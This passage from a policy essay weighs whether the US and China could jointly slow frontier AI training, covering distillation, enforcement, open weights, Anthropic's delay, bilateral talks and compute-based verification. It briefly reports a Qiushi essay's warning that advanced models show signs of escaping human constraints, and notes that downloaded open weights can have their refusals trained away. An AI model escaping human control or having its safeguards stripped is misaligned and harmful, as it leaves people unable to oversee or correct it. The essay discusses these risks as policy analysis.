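It also matters whether labs slow down training or releases. If an American lab kept training models but stopped releasing them, its rivals could not train on the new models' answers, while the lab would keep improving. If it stopped training but kept selling its latest model, rivals could keep collecting that model's answers to train their own.

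The evidence suggests that distillation has helped China substantially but doesn't account for most of its progress, so an American slowdown would probably slow China less than the United States. The United States can also use chip controls to slow China. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, called access to chips and chipmaking tools the most significant controllable factor in whether China closes the gap. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei relies on this when he answers the objection about China, arguing that America has other ways to hold China back and a large enough lead to take reasonable precautions.

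### If Beijing controls the companies

Governments would sign an agreement, but companies train the models. If Beijing directs China's AI companies, it could tell them to stop. Otherwise, it would have to write a rule, inspect competing companies and punish any that broke the rule.

The second task is harder, but a limit on training requires only the power to forbid, and Beijing has plenty of that, as Meta found with Manus. There is much less evidence that Beijing tells companies what to build, but an agreement wouldn't require that. The number of companies is also falling. Asia Society's report from the 2026 World AI Conference in Shanghai says that far fewer models were on show than a year earlier, when there were more than 100. Beijing's reach is weakest abroad, where Chinese developers rent the computers for their biggest training runs.

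*The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate* (Wang, 2026) describes Chinese AI as a state-led initiative whose company leaders know that the state decides what limits they must obey. Beijing would therefore negotiate with a unified position, while American negotiators would answer to courts, companies and campaigners who disagree with one another. That should make a Chinese promise easier to carry out, but a breach is also easier to hide because China has few independent journalists or organisations that could expose one.

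The three accounts of Chinese AI lead to different expectations:

| Account | Would an American slowdown slow China? | Could Beijing enforce a limit? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A state-backed campaign | Yes, a great deal | Yes, by giving orders | A state that secretly backed copying might secretly break the limit |
| Competing firms | Partly; their own engineering would continue | Yes, but only by policing rivals who each gain from cheating | Inspection |
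| A state that follows | Partly | More easily each year, as state investment grows and companies disappear | Beijing may not want to give up a success it has only just adopted |

The rivalry argument fits none of these accounts very well. It depends on Chinese companies being able to advance without American models, as in the second account, and on a state determined to win whatever America does, which is closer to the first. Both assumptions could be true, but an official who makes this argument can't consistently claim that copying is the core of Chinese AI.

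### Open weights

A limit on training could work even if companies publish their weights, because it applies before the model exists. A limit on use would be much harder to enforce once the weights are public. If the two governments agreed to keep models above a certain level of skill at cyberattacks away from the public, they could shut down an API, but they could not recall a model that people had already downloaded. Those people could also train away its refusals. The governments would therefore have to test each model before release and keep the weights of dangerous ones private.

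Beijing could use its draft export rules to restrict large models, but China would then lose some of the influence that Xi seeks through openness. The managers whom Asia Society's contributors met in Shanghai said nobody in government had pressed them to close their models.

One advantage of open weights for an agreement is that each side can test the other's published models on its own computers, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2, without asking permission or trusting the developer's results.

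### Anthropic's delay

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. In the passage that StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei says the main reasons were better security for the model's weights and better alignment, meaning how reliably the model does what its developers intend. He adds that no incident prompted the delay.

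Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in such a close race. But Lifland reports that in the AI Futures Project's model, the delay would push back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, an estimate he thinks is slightly too low. Anthropic postponed one training run but did not stop its research.

Lifland expects more from another step in Amodei's new essay, a waiting period before a company may use a new model to help build the next one. The wait interrupts the process by which AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait, and Amodei proposes 60 to 90 days for the whole industry.

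| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, kept up as AI research accelerates | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

These are medians with wide uncertainty, and the second row generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. Even so, they give a rough idea of how large the supposed gift to China would be. Two or three days is a tiny part of a four-month lead, but a two-month delay would use up half of it if China didn't slow down at all. Better security also protects the lead, since anyone who stole the weights wouldn't need to distil the model.

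Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still opposes a full stop. Lifland quotes him as calling a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that America is serious, and then try to negotiate a joint slowdown. He would resume only if Beijing seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as America could without losing.

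### Signs of concern in China

The hardest part of the third premise to judge is whether Beijing would respond to such a signal. On 3 November 2026 China's planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, as the Chinese outlet ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a "safety valve"*.

The same month, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published the essay *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* The essay warned that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. According to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence*, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet.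 The essay doesn't commit the government to anything, but *Qiushi* would be very unlikely to print it if the leadership considered the subject a Western distraction.

Chinese labs seem less worried. Asia Society's Alvin Wang Graylin found in Shanghai that they generally treat safety as compliance with government rules, not as a research priority of their own. Few prioritized the risk of losing control of AI, although some Chinese safety institutes were paying it more attention. When regulators spoke of safety, they mostly meant control of information. Graylin therefore expected proposals about loss of control to make little progress, and thought the two countries could more easily cooperate against criminals and terrorists who use AI.

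He was describing July, before the *Qiushi* essay, so official thinking may have changed since. The labs' attitude is also less of an obstacle than it looks, because companies that do only what the rules require will take loss of control seriously if Beijing writes it into the rules. Several people told Graylin that American chip controls make safety worse, because labs short of computing power cut back on testing. Those people have an obvious interest in saying so, but the mechanism is plausible.

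### From Chengdu to Shenzhen

Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start new talks on AI safety. At the July talks in Chengdu, US Commerce Department officials raised the narrower issue of distillation with Chinese regulators but got no concrete commitments, according to a Reuters investigation carried by AsiaOne. If the two governments can't agree on what counts as improper copying, agreeing to limit training will be much harder.

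The two leaders set up a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for warning each other about serious incidents at their Washington summit in September. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are nearly identical except that the American version uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that the summit brought no major breakthroughs, though analysts valued the working groups. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that nobody had said which incidents would justify a warning. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that nearly two months later, public statements still didn't specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an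 alert.

Before the next meeting, Bessent said he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Shared testing methods would be useful groundwork for any limit on what companies may release.

After the Shenzhen meeting on 19 November, Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that no major military operation should start without a human involved (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), doesn't mention a military agreement, but says Xi called for coordination against AI's safety risks and for AI to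 remain under human control. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the military understanding will work.

Nothing announced in Shenzhen restricts the training or release of a model. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump opposed global AI rules at the wider summit there. Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) reports that the disputes over chips and export controls remained. Bessent said American labs had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

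### Verification and trust

Sceptics doubt that either country could check whether the other was keeping to a limit. A limit might, for example, ban training runs above 10²⁶ operations. An H200 chip running at 40% of its top speed performs about 3.4 × 10¹⁹ operations a day, so a run of that size would take about 29,000 of them 100 days. They would draw perhaps 40 megawatts, and inspectors could probably find a site that large from its power supply. The inspectors would then have to work out whether the chips were training a model or answering customers' questions. A developer could also split the work among several sites, though this would make training slower.

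Better methods would also weaken a limit on computation, since they let developers reach the same capability with less of it, as Moonshot apparently did with Kimi K2 Thinking. The limit would have to be lowered every year to keep capabilities from rising.

Neither side trusts the other much. Chinese participants in Shanghai told Graylin that they doubted America would honour an agreement. American sceptics, as Graylin presents them, think Beijing's offers require it to give up little and would require Washington to give up a lot. Chinese companies most often ask to be removed from American restriction lists, which would give them real capabilities in return for goodwill. Wang adds that Beijing's idea of AI safety includes the security of the regime, so a joint safety standard might make censorship seem more respectable.

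Graylin thinks the sceptics are right about Beijing's motives but wrong to conclude that agreements are useless. He argues that an arrangement is worth having if it improves on the present and gives each side a new way to check on the other. He suggests a shared vocabulary for incidents, tests that both countries recognise, and a conditional trial removal of some companies from the lists. As a precedent, he cites the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, which the United States and the Soviet Union made while expecting to remain enemies. Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that former American officials similarly argue that safety talks give Washington insight into China's advances and weaknesses.

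This is a good argument for incident warnings and joint testing, but it doesn't easily extend to a slowdown. Captains could see whether the other navy's ships were keeping their distance, but a training run is hidden inside a building. A joint slowdown would need inspectors in data centres, or an equally reliable way to tell what the chips are doing, and neither government has publicly offered that. Graylin sees a more basic obstacle, saying Washington has neither officials equipped to carry out such a technical arrangement nor a political coalition to sustain it.
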